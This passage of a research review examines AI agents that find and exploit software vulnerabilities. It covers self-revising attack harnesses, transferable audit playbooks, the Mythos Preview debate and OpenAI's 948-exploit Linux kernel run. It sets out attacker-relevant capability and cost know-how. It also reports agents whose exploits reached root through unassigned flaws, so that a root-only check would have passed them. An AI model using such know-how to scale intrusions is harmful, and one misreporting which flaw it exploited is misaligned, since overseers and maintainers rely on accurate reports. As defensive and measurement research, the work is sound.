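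How an agent can use these advantages depends on whether it can reset its target. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if an attacker can copy it or return it to its starting condition, as with a program file on the attacker's own computer. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier attempts, as a login page does when it locks an account after several wrong passwords.

An agent can learn during the attack itself if the target can be reset, because a failed attempt wastes only computation. If the target keeps the effects of failures, the agent has to learn beforehand on practice targets and then apply the lessons in a single attempt. An agent searching a private copy of a program for vulnerabilities can reset that copy, even if the eventual attack is on a live system that can't be reset.

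### What eight GPU hours bought

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on an H100 data-centre GPU, for less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, in the harness published with NYU CTF Bench, and allowed no help from a stronger model or outside sources. They divided 90 InterCode-CTF tasks into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

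The agent could improve in five ways. During the test, it could retry a task, take more rounds of action within one attempt, or rewrite its own instructions after a failure. Before the test, it could fine-tune its model on its successful practice attempts or rewrite its workflow, the sequence of planning and tool use that the harness follows. The table shows how many test tasks each version left unsolved on average.

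| Change to the agent | Attempts per task | Tasks unsolved, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 15.1 or 16.2 (two estimates) |
| 30 rounds per attempt instead of 20 | 1 | 15.1 |
| Fine-tuning on 33 successes, five passes | 1 | 16.8 |
| Workflow after two revisions | 1 | 13.2 |
| Plain retries | 10 | 7.0 |
| Retries with rewritten instructions | 10 | 6.7 |

The unchanged agent solved 58% of the tasks in one attempt. Within the eight GPU hours, rewriting the instructions after each failure worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

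However, the 40% gain compares one attempt with as many as 15, and most of it came from trying again. Ten retries with nothing learned in between solved about 81% of the tasks, a gain of 39%. Learning helped a little more early on, when five attempts with rewritten instructions did about as well as seven without.

Fine-tuning used only the 33 practice attempts that had succeeded. Collecting them, training the model and testing it took 7.1 of the eight GPU hours. Wei and colleagues report that five passes through these examples improved results on the test tasks across different numbers of retries, but their counts of unsolved tasks show no improvement for single attempts. The two estimates for the unchanged agent also differ by more than the change after training, so the effect is hard to distinguish from chance.

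After ten passes, the model solved more practice tasks on its first attempt, but fewer practice and test tasks when it had many attempts. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever worked before, so its attempts become more alike and a retry tends to fail in the same way as the previous attempt. Runs in which the agent issued the same command until it ran out of rounds rose from 0.9 to 1.8 per 36 tasks. Someone who plans to retry many times may therefore prefer a model that is less accurate on its first attempt but varies its attempts more.

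The revised workflow gave the largest improvement in a single attempt, about three tasks. The number of runs that failed because the harness couldn't read the agent's replies fell from 2.9 to zero, so the agent may mostly have learned to operate its harness.

These results are weak evidence about current models. The tasks were the high-school exercises of InterCode-CTF, 95% of which Palisade Research had already solved. On harder exercises, the same Qwen agent initially solved an average of only 2.6 of Cybench's 40 tasks and 6.5 of NYU CTF Bench's 200 in one attempt, and ten extra rounds made almost no difference.

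### Learning from failures or simply retrying

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared learning with retrying more directly by giving both approaches up to 16 attempts per target. After a failed attempt, the learning agent diagnoses the failure and writes several revised versions of its harness. A revision can change the agent's strategy, its rules for using the command line, the way the harness presents results, or its notes on particular techniques. The next round of revisions builds on the more promising versions.

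The researchers tested four models on capture-the-flag tasks, simulated break-ins and the exploitation of known vulnerabilities. After four plain attempts, twelve more added only 1.4 percentage points on average. The self-revising agent scored 13.6 points higher than 16 plain retries and used 17.5% fewer tokens. It led in all 16 combinations of model and test, by 5 to 39 points.

Learning helped Fan and colleagues' agent much more than it helped Wei and colleagues' agent, perhaps because Wei's agent was still solving new tasks by retrying. Once retries stop producing successes, only a different approach can help. Fan's agent could also change much more than its opening instructions.

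But these revisions are specific to one target, and the agent needs up to 16 attempts at it. Sharing lessons between targets worked much less well. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, an existing method that builds a single playbook from experience across targets, with four attempts per target. In 9 of the 16 combinations, ACE solved fewer targets than four plain retries. With the model Kimi-K2.5, keeping a separate playbook for each target and allowing 16 attempts raised ACE's score on capture-the-flag tasks from 34.4% to 43.2%, but the self-revising agent reached 54.7%.

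Fan and colleagues did not test agents on finding vulnerabilities in source code, where a shared method may be more useful. Exploiting different targets requires different tools and techniques, but auditing source code involves similar work in most programs, such as tracing where outside data enters and which checks it passes.

### A playbook learned from 813 advisories

Wang and colleagues used EvoHunt, their system for writing audit playbooks, to test whether an agent can learn such a method. EvoHunt starts with an empty playbook. One agent audits a batch of programs with known vulnerabilities, another compares the findings with the published advisories, and a third edits the playbook to address the failures. The system then tests the edited and current playbooks on the next batch and keeps the better one. The model and harness stay the same throughout. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 each produced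 a playbook this way, through 38 accepted revisions.

The 813 practice advisories date from 2023 to 2025, and the 371 test advisories date from January to April 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so the model is unlikely to have learned the test cases from their advisories. About a quarter of the test repositories also appeared in the practice set, with different vulnerabilities.

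In the next table, a working exploit means the agent identified the target and demonstrated the full security consequence on a running copy. The last column gives the share of false alarms in samples of 15 to 29 other findings that the study's automatic judge, itself GPT-5.4, had rated severe.

| Model | Playbook | Targets identified, of 371 | With a working exploit | False alarms in the sample |
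|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | 6 (1.6%) | 4 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Its own | 23 (6.2%) | 23 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | None | 36 (9.7%) | 18 | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | Its own | 42 (11.3%) | 31 | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 9 (2.4%) | 8 | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GPT-5.4 | 19 (5.1%) | 17 | 29% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | From GLM-5.1 | 24 (6.5%) | 15 | 26% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | None | 4 (1.1%) | 4 | 71% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GPT-5.4 | 7 (1.9%) | 3 | 44% |
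| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | From GLM-5.1 | 17 (4.6%) | 7 | 65% |

GPT-5.4's working exploits rose from 4 to 23, or from 1.1% to 6.2% of the targets. The study's individual cases suggest this was more than luck. With the playbook, GPT-5.4 identified 19 targets it had previously missed and lost only 2 of the 6 it had found before.

GLM-5.1's improvement is less certain. It gained 26 targets but lost 20, so its net gain of 6 could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that a playbook can make an agent overlook simple bugs by directing its attention elsewhere. That may explain some of the losses, but each case was run only once, so ordinary variation between runs would also produce losses. GLM-5.1's working exploits rose from 18 to 31, which is better evidence that its playbook helped.

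The two playbooks changed behaviour in different ways. GPT-5.4's playbook limits an audit to a few parts of the program at a time and requires the agent to rule out competing explanations before it reports anything. With this playbook, GPT-5.4 supplied a working exploit for every target it identified, and all 25 of the other findings sampled were real. GLM-5.1's playbook repeats the instruction to keep searching after a discovery. The number of reports rose from 447 to 645, and the rate of false alarms changed little.

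Both playbooks contain instructions on method and descriptions of vulnerability types, and nearly every accepted revision changed both parts. Wang and colleagues did not remove either part to measure its effect, or compare the playbooks with one written by a person. A single page of instructions for GPT-5.4 to prove its findings might have produced much of the gain.

They also ran the learning process only once for each model, so another run could produce a better or worse playbook. They present the two results as evidence that the process can work, and do not claim that the results are typical. Many organisations could afford to repeat the process. The subscriptions cost roughly $1,400 in total, about $800 for GPT-5.4's playbook and $576 for GLM-5.1's.

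### Why a sixfold gain leaves most targets unfound

GPT-5.4 with its playbook still missed 348 of the 371 targets. The ratio is large mainly because the starting number was small. If GLM-5.1 had also gained 19 exploits, going from 18 to 37, its total would have roughly doubled. Even with its playbook, GPT-5.4 identified fewer targets than GLM-5.1 did without one, though the two ran in different harnesses.

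Playbooks can correct only some causes of failure. An instruction to demand proof helps an agent that already suspects the right flaw, but not one that never reads the relevant file or misunderstands the code. The study also limited each run to 20 turns and two hours, which may have been too little for some of the larger programs.

However, the score understates how much the agent found. Besides the 23 targets, GPT-5.4 with the playbook reported 97 other flaws that the judge rated as severe, compared with 28 without it. If the samples are representative, the number of real, severe findings rose from about 26 to about 120. These totals depend on the judge's ratings, and some of the findings may be duplicates or already known. EvoHunt has also led to the discovery of 28 confirmed vulnerabilities in 18 open-source projects, but the study has no matching count for the same agents without playbooks.

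If every program cost the median of about $2 to audit, auditing all 371 would cost roughly $740, or $32 per working exploit. The actual cost may be higher, because the median doesn't reflect how expensive the costliest runs were.

Different agents also found different targets. The study's eleven setups, which included OpenAI's commercial scanner Codex Security, together identified 116 of the 371 targets (31%), while the best single setup identified 42. Running several different models and playbooks may therefore find more than perfecting one. But running one agent eleven times would also have produced some of this variety, and Wang and colleagues did not test that.

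### Text that works for other models

In the EvoHunt experiments, GLM-5.1's playbook helped other models the most, although its benefit to GLM-5.1 itself was the least certain. It raised Qwen3.6-27B from 2.4% to 6.5% of the targets and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 1.1% to 4.6%. Working exploits rose proportionally less, from 8 to 15 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 4 to 7 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4's playbook barely helped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only a small part of its network for each token.

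Wang and colleagues' explanation is that GPT-5.4's playbook leaves important decisions to the model using it, such as which parts of a program to focus on and when to stop, while GLM-5.1's playbook spells out the steps, which helps a model that makes those decisions badly. Each Qwen model also received a short supplement, which the researchers' system wrote to correct that model's mistakes in following the playbook. The published results give only the combined effect of the playbook and supplement, so they don't show how well the playbook works alone.

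In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found stronger transfer on CyberGym. SelfOp traces each of an agent's failures to missing or ineffective guidance, rewrites the agent's instructions accordingly, and keeps only lessons that recur across tasks. It needed fewer than 200 practice tasks and no model stronger than the one it was improving.

| Model doing the work | Original instructions | Instructions it learned itself | Instructions the other model learned |
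|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 67.5% | 62% |

The smaller model did better with the larger model's instructions than with its own, and came within 2.5 points of the larger model's best result. The larger model also benefited from the smaller model's instructions. The instructions therefore probably did more than correct habits peculiar to one model. But both models come from OpenAI, and their task was to reproduce known vulnerabilities, not to find new ones.

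A text file spreads more easily than improved weights because the recipient needs no special hardware and can keep using the same model. Fine-tuned weights for a 27-billion-parameter model typically take up tens of gigabytes, and they don't work in a different model. Anyone can email a 2,000-line playbook, and the recipient can give it to a commercial model whose weights are secret. The recipient can also read the playbook, remove bad instructions or add new ones, and use the result immediately. Defenders have the same advantages. *PRECEPT* (2026) describes a related method by which coding agents learn not to repeat vulnerabilities in the code they write.

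A borrowed playbook does not make a small model as good as a large one, and it may not save money. Qwen3.6-27B cost about $0.80 per program, half as much as GLM-5.1, but with GLM-5.1's playbook it produced only about half as many working exploits, so both cost roughly $20 per exploit. A playbook can also become less useful when a provider updates a model without notice, because its instructions were written for the earlier version's behavior. The playbook's owner might then have to pay for more practice runs to adapt it, though probably fewer than the original required.

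## How much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the system around it

After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, two critics replied that older and cheaper models could find the same flaws with a good enough system around them. Anthropic's strongest results are in exploiting flaws and its critics' strongest results are in finding them, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

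### Changing only the model

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the models had to turn flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment as a formal benchmark, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 other attempts.

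According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test, the benchmark supplies 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered, so the models did not have to find these flaws. With only 50 categories, many of the 181 exploits must use the same flaws. The target also lacked the browser's process sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone would not have let an attacker take over a user's computer.

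In the other test, each model made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each attempt from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of the program's execution. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two lowest tiers, one at tier 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest tiers, a little over twice as many, as well as a handful at tiers 3 and 4 and ten at tier 5, all on fully patched software.

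Two public benchmarks show a similar gap between models in exploitation when the harness stays the same. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 browser-engine bugs, counting runs with and without coaching. No other model did so on any bug in the same harness. On ExploitGym's 898 tasks, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw within two hours in 157, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts. In both benchmarks, the agent is told about the flaw.

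A third test required the models to find the flaw as well. It used 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that became public after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, and it stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best Anthropic model. The dollar total can depend heavily on one or two valuable contracts, so it is a poor measure of how much better the model was at finding flaws.

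Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. They recommend that defenders use generally available models for this work.

### What weaker models find in a good system

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports a test by Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs vulnerabilities. Fort gave eight models the function in which Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, along with a short explanation of where the function's data came from. All eight recognised the flaw in a single reply, including one that activates only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The models did much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only one explained it fully, and one declared the code sound.

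Choosing the function in advance removed most of the search. In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of Fort's results, a critic compares the task to finding a needle next to a single straw instead of in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged that the tests did not cover autonomous search or working exploits, but argued that a well-designed system would select the code for the model to examine.

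After another critic raised the problem of false alarms, Fort tested six of the models on the repaired function, three times each. They had recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. At those rates, in the earlier example of 10,000 places with 20 flaws, about 0.3% of reports would be correct, compared with 0.2% for places chosen at random. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because repaired code looks more like vulnerable code than most sound code does.

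In *System Over Model*, Fort then tested a simple scanner that needs no hand-picked function. It gives a small model one file at a time, prompts it to list suspected flaws, and has it re-examine each one several times. Three of the models were used in both experiments. When asked a single question about the chosen function, they recognised the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired code in 4 of 9. In the scanner, which gave them the whole file, they found the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and raised a false alarm about that flaw in 1 of 9. The scanner seems to have made the models raise fewer false alarms but miss the real flaw more often, though nine runs are very few and the models also had more code to examine.

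Fort also ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with help from coding assistants and reports that several were real. A maintainer had confirmed at least one, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating a memory bug about 26 years old. This is better evidence of discovery than the first experiment because nobody had selected the code beforehand. However, Fort doesn't say which models the coding assistants used, so a stronger model may have done much of the final checking.

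In an independent test, *System Over Model, Tested* ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings passed the checks, but only one was a real defect, and it was not the flaw Mythos Preview had found. Missing that flaw was mostly bad luck, because Gemma recognised it in all 17 repeat scans of the file. The false alarms were harder to remove. An extra check on whether an attacker could reach the suspected code, using the same model, cut the 30 findings to 5. The paper lists those five as still needing checks by hand, so the filter may have removed the one real defect too.

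*Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* (Provos, 2026) makes the stronger claim that vulnerability discovery depends on how the work is organised and does not require the best model. In Niels Provos's harness, IronCurtain, a coordinating agent assigns tasks to other agents and records their results in a journal. He tested it on the flawed OpenBSD code that he had added himself in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw but did not demonstrate it. Provos then guided Opus 4.6 by hand until it crashed a running system.

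His later discoveries are more relevant, because nobody knew where those flaws were. IronCurtain found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. For one project, Provos replaced Anthropic's models with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, and left the rest of the system unchanged. The system found an 18-year-old flaw and produced a proof of concept.

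Provos did not run the same models on the same software in a plain harness, so these discoveries don't show how much IronCurtain added. Opus 4.6 had already found many serious vulnerabilities without IronCurtain, and GLM-5.1 had identified 36 of EvoHunt's 371 targets in an ordinary programming harness. Anthropic's harness for finding unknown flaws was also simple. It ran Claude Code with a one-paragraph instruction, gave each agent a different file to focus on, and had another agent check the reports.

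A later comparison has the same weakness. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* credits AISLE and Anthropic with three officially catalogued FreeBSD vulnerabilities each in the same release cycle. The tally doesn't show how much either company searched, and AISLE's main system has used many models, including Anthropic's.

The table compares the main results by where the model had to look, whether the flaw was already public, how many false alarms there were, and which stage the result concerns.

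| Result | Where the model had to look | Already public? | False alarms | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on Firefox | Crashes supplied | Yes, and repaired | Excluded by running the exploits | Exploitation |
| Mythos Preview on 7,000 entry points | Entry point supplied | No for the ten takeovers | Low, because a crash had to occur | Discovery and exploitation |
| Fort's small models on one function | Function supplied | Yes | 12 of 18 runs on repaired code | Recognition |
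| Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel | Every file | No for the new bugs | Unknown among hundreds of findings | Discovery |
| Provos's OpenBSD test | Flawed code supplied | Yes | Not reported | Reproduction |
| Provos's later searches | Project supplied | No | Not reported | Discovery |

Fort and Provos give good evidence that finding vulnerabilities does not require a model like Mythos Preview. Neither shows that a cheaper model would find as many as Mythos Preview in the same software, or that any harness would let it exploit them as often.

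### A pipeline that hardly needed its model

A combined score can also credit the model with work that other software did. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, using a C program of about 550 lines where they had planted nine vulnerabilities. Their pipeline combined several copies of a language model with only 1.2 billion parameters, text patterns that flag risky code, hand-made test inputs, and a sanitizer to confirm crashes.

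The full pipeline found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes on a laptop. When the researchers removed the patterns, the hand-made inputs and a step that corrected the labels on findings, the same model cited the right line for two vulnerabilities and triggered none of them. Its suggested test inputs contained placeholder text and incomplete commands.

The pipeline scored 9 out of 9, but the patterns and hand-made inputs accounted for seven of the nine discoveries, and the one discovery credited to the model's own citations duplicated another component's work. By that account, the pipeline could have found all nine without the model. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the 9 out of 9 alone that a tiny model can find vulnerabilities, or from both scores that a good harness made the tiny model capable.

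The score of 9 out of 9 is also a poor estimate of how the pipeline would perform elsewhere, because Riegler and colleagues had refined it over five versions against the same nine vulnerabilities. An early version scored 100% by mistake because it read the answers from comments in the source code. The researchers never tested a larger model, so they do not claim that systems matter more than models. Running the system and the model each without the other is a useful precaution.

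### What a clean comparison needs

To separate the two contributions, researchers should run every model in every harness several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, expresses each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between runs

The interaction is the part that depends on the pairing, for example when a harness helps one model much more than another. Suppose two models produce these scores, with no variation between runs:

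| Illustrative scores | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% |
| Strong model | 50% | 52% |

The model effect accounts for about 83% of the variation, the harness effect for 10% and the interaction for 7%. If a second weak model, scoring 12% and 31% with the same harnesses, replaces the strong one, the harness effect accounts for over 99%. A statement such as "the harness explains 17% of performance" therefore applies only to the models and harnesses compared.

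This helps explain why published comparisons disagree. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while twelve models' scores spanned 16.8 points in one harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many general benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Its models differed by only 2.5 to 5 points within any one harness, so there was little model variation to measure.

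A fair comparison also needs equal budgets, and the choice of budget can change the result. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents must find a vulnerability without being given a description of it, demonstrate it and repair it. With limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code and 5.4% in OpenHands, which used up its budget by reading whole files. On a larger set of tasks with the same limits, GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 37.9%, but Opus 4.6 completed 62.6% when the spending limit was removed. Most of the apparent gap between the models came from the higher price of Opus 4.6, so researchers should compare systems at several budgets.

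The vulnerabilities should also be new to the models and to the people who designed the harness. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, come closest to meeting these conditions. They tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a real program whose vulnerabilities were not public, and confirmed 265 distinct ones. Using four of the models, they then compared a minimal prompt with detailed instructions plus a map of the program's function calls and data flows. The table shows how much the instructions and map raised the number of findings, weighted by severity and averaged over two runs.

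| Model | Gain from instructions and map |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% |

Even the minimal version kept the rest of the harness, including the selection of suspicious files and a second look at each finding. The study therefore measures the value of better instructions and context, and probably understates the value of a whole harness. Results also varied considerably between two runs of the same model, and one run found on average only 68% to 91% of what both found together, depending on the model. The 2% gain is within that variation, and two runs are too few to measure the 20% gain precisely.

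### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare because ten extra points may be easy to achieve on one and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). It measures how much more training computation would produce the same improvement as a given technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved the model as much as five times the training computation would have.

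If every tenfold increase in training compute adds b points to a score and a harness adds d points, the harness's compute-equivalent gain is 10^(d/b). For example, if b is 15 and d is 10, the gain is about 4.6.

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to published results on better prompts, tools, scaffolding, methods of choosing among answers, and additional training data. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Techniques that required fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates describe the models of 2023, and the researchers ran no experiments of their own.

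The measure is difficult to apply to the argument about Mythos Preview because it requires scores from a series of similar models whose training computation is known, and developers no longer publish that figure for their best models. Mythos Preview may also differ from Opus 4.6 in its data and training methods, so more computation alone might not reproduce the difference. The result also depends on the model, since the additions that raised Gemma's findings by 86% would give GPT-5.5 almost no benefit.

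A rougher method is to compare the effect of changing the harness with the effect of switching models. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the feedback helped more than replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Kimi-K3 and less than replacing it with Qwen3.8-Max.

Neither measure includes the cost of running the agent. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), agents judge whether a known vulnerability in one piece of software endangers another that depends on it. GPT-5.4 mini performed about equally well in Codex and OpenCode but used roughly four times as many tokens in Codex.

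### When a harness adds nothing

A harness works only with a model that can follow its procedures. When Provos tried a smaller version of Qwen 3.5 in IronCurtain, the model could not run the workflow at all. He accepts that model quality still "sets the floor", though he believes many widely available models now exceed it. The minimum model quality needed also depends on the task. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' tests, a 4-billion-parameter model solved most of the six easier tasks, but the four harder ones required a 27-billion-parameter model in the same harness.

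A strong model may gain little from a harness, as Shi and colleagues' tests of feedback suggested. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on automated break-in tests, reports that researchers gradually replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones as models improved, although smaller models still benefited from more structure. Results from general programming are consistent with this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports scores of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different harnesses and 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range combines two models, so the differences due to the harness may be even smaller.

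Part of this pattern would appear even if a harness multiplied every model's odds of success by the same factor. If that factor were 2.7, a model that succeeds 1% of the time would rise to 2.7%, one at 50% would rise to 73%, and one at 99% would rise to 99.6%. The weakest model has the largest relative gain, the middle one gains the most percentage points, and the strongest has almost no room to improve. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same results, depending on how they express the gain.

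In *Harness-Bench* (2026), the link between a model's strength and how much its results varied between harnesses depended on how success was measured. The paper tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. On one measure, stronger models tended to vary less between harnesses (a correlation of -0.73). On a stricter measure, this relationship disappeared (+0.16).

GPT-5.5 gained only 2% in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, probably because it could already work out the information in the instructions and map. A shortage of flaws left to find is a less likely explanation, because no combination of model and agent software found more than 60.4% of the confirmed flaws in its two runs. The additions did reduce GPT-5.5's share of unconfirmed reports, so they may still have been worth using.

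A harness can also suit a model because the developer trained the model with it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 percentage points when they were run in another, while models without that training varied far less. For a model fine-tuned this way, the "model effect" includes some of the effect of its training harness.

The point at which a harness becomes unnecessary also depends on the task. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing from better instructions and context when searching for flaws in ordinary application code, but moving from a bare harness to Codex still helped it exploit bugs in the browser engine V8.

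## What large automated searches have found and what they cost

In the experiment described in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, Heelan used o3 to find one previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and enforces permissions. In October 2026, OpenAI ran a pipeline of agents on the same kernel. Its report, *A thousand fewer paths to root*, lists 948 validated vulnerabilities, each with a generated patch, for $1.2 million in API costs. All 948 allow local privilege escalation, meaning that someone with an ordinary account can gain root (administrator) access.

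Searches like this one show how much the improvements help with software in use. But most of the figures come from the companies that built the systems, and a "finding" can be anything from a crash to full control of a machine.

### The Linux kernel search, stage by stage

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits in a single run* describes how the pipeline worked. One group of agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group searched them and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine. Others then tried to turn the most promising flaws into exploits on machines with the standard protections of a common Linux distribution.

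The table shows the number of flaws or exploits left at each of these stages, and its last column divides the total cost of $1,213,430 by that number. The figure of 1,238 comes from Punto Informatico's *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI*.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage | Share of all candidates | Whole bill per item left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 | – | 100% | $526 |
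| Reproduced on a running kernel | 1,724 | 74.7% | 74.7% | $704 |
| Judged to allow root access | 1,238 | 71.8% | 53.6% | $980 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | 94.4% | 50.6% | $1,038 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 948 | 81.1% | 41.1% | $1,280 |

The upper figures in the last column overstate the cost of reaching those stages, because the bill also covered the later stages. It included work that the final count leaves out, such as proofs of concept for 291 flaws that leak information.

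Many real flaws have consequences other than root access, so most of the fall from 1,724 to 1,238 is not a failure. Once the agents had judged that a flaw allowed root access, they produced a working exploit 94% of the time. Fewer flaws dropped out at exploitation than at any other step, although it was the hardest step for nearly every model in Lee and Brumley's browser-engine tests. The kernel agents had the advantage of choosing which flaws to pursue.

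Narrowing the code before the search probably saved a lot of money. Enter.co's *OpenAI: su IA encontró 948 exploits de privilegios en Linux* reports that the selection contained 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines. The run therefore cost about 43 cents per line, and at that rate the full 40 million lines would have cost about $17 million. The real saving was probably smaller, because code that ordinary users cannot reach would have produced fewer flaws to test and exploit. In the selected code, the agents found about one root vulnerability per 3,000 lines.

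Accounts of the run differ on why the agents could not reproduce 584 of the candidates. Punto Informatico calls them false positives. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* attributes only 3% of them to incorrect analysis by the model, which would be about 18 candidates. A real flaw may not be reproducible in a virtual machine, for example because it needs particular hardware, but it can't count as confirmed until somebody triggers it.

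The final step removed duplicates, reducing 1,169 exploits to 948 vulnerabilities. According to Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI meldet 948 Wege zu Root-Rechten unter Linux*, OpenAI grouped the exploits by the patches that would fix them. The total therefore depends partly on how the agents wrote the patches, because two flaws could be counted as one if a broad patch fixed both, or one flaw could be counted twice if it had two narrow patches.

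### Root access by the wrong route

In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits. Human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. The attacks worked, so a check for root access alone would have passed all 200.

If a report pairs an exploit with the wrong flaw, a maintainer could fix that flaw and leave the exploit working. The mismatch also makes the flaw look more serious than anyone has shown it to be. At the same 10% error rate, about 117 of the 1,169 later exploits would have been wrongly matched, but OpenAI had by then tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit used its assigned flaw. Its security researchers still review every exploit, patch and severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

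### How many were new and how many were dangerous

By the time OpenAI finished its manual analysis, ten days after the run began, maintainers had fixed 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the kernel. Another 43 had patches waiting, and people were publicly reporting or discussing 299 more. Help Net Security cites these figures as evidence that maintainers work quickly, while TechRadar concludes that many of the flaws were not new. Both could be partly right, since OpenAI was reporting flaws while other people were searching the same code.

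If other people had found all 403 of these flaws independently, OpenAI's search would have contributed 545 new ones at about $2,230 each. That is still cheap by the standards of human research, but the cost of each new discovery depends on how many of the flaws other people also find, not only on the bill for the run.

The number of flaws found is also a poor measure of danger. In July 2026, Sultan (2026) assessed 481 kernel flaws that had entered the public CVE catalogue that month (*Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*) and judged that none required an emergency patch across the industry. A few were urgent for particular setups, including one that let a guest virtual machine take over its host. OpenAI's run found different flaws, most of which could well be more serious because each came with a working exploit. Even so, a local privilege escalation is useful only to an attacker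 who already has some access to the machine.

OpenAI's researchers are more concerned, and advise assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches effectively has root access. This advice holds however many of the 948 flaws were new, because an attacker needs only one working exploit.

### Three runs in five months

In earlier searches of Linux, OpenAI developed 24 root exploits with GPT-5.5-Cyber in June 2026 and 166 with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The July run cost $513,690, or about $3,090 per exploit. The October run produced 5.7 times as many exploits as the July run for 2.4 times the money, so each exploit cost 59% less.

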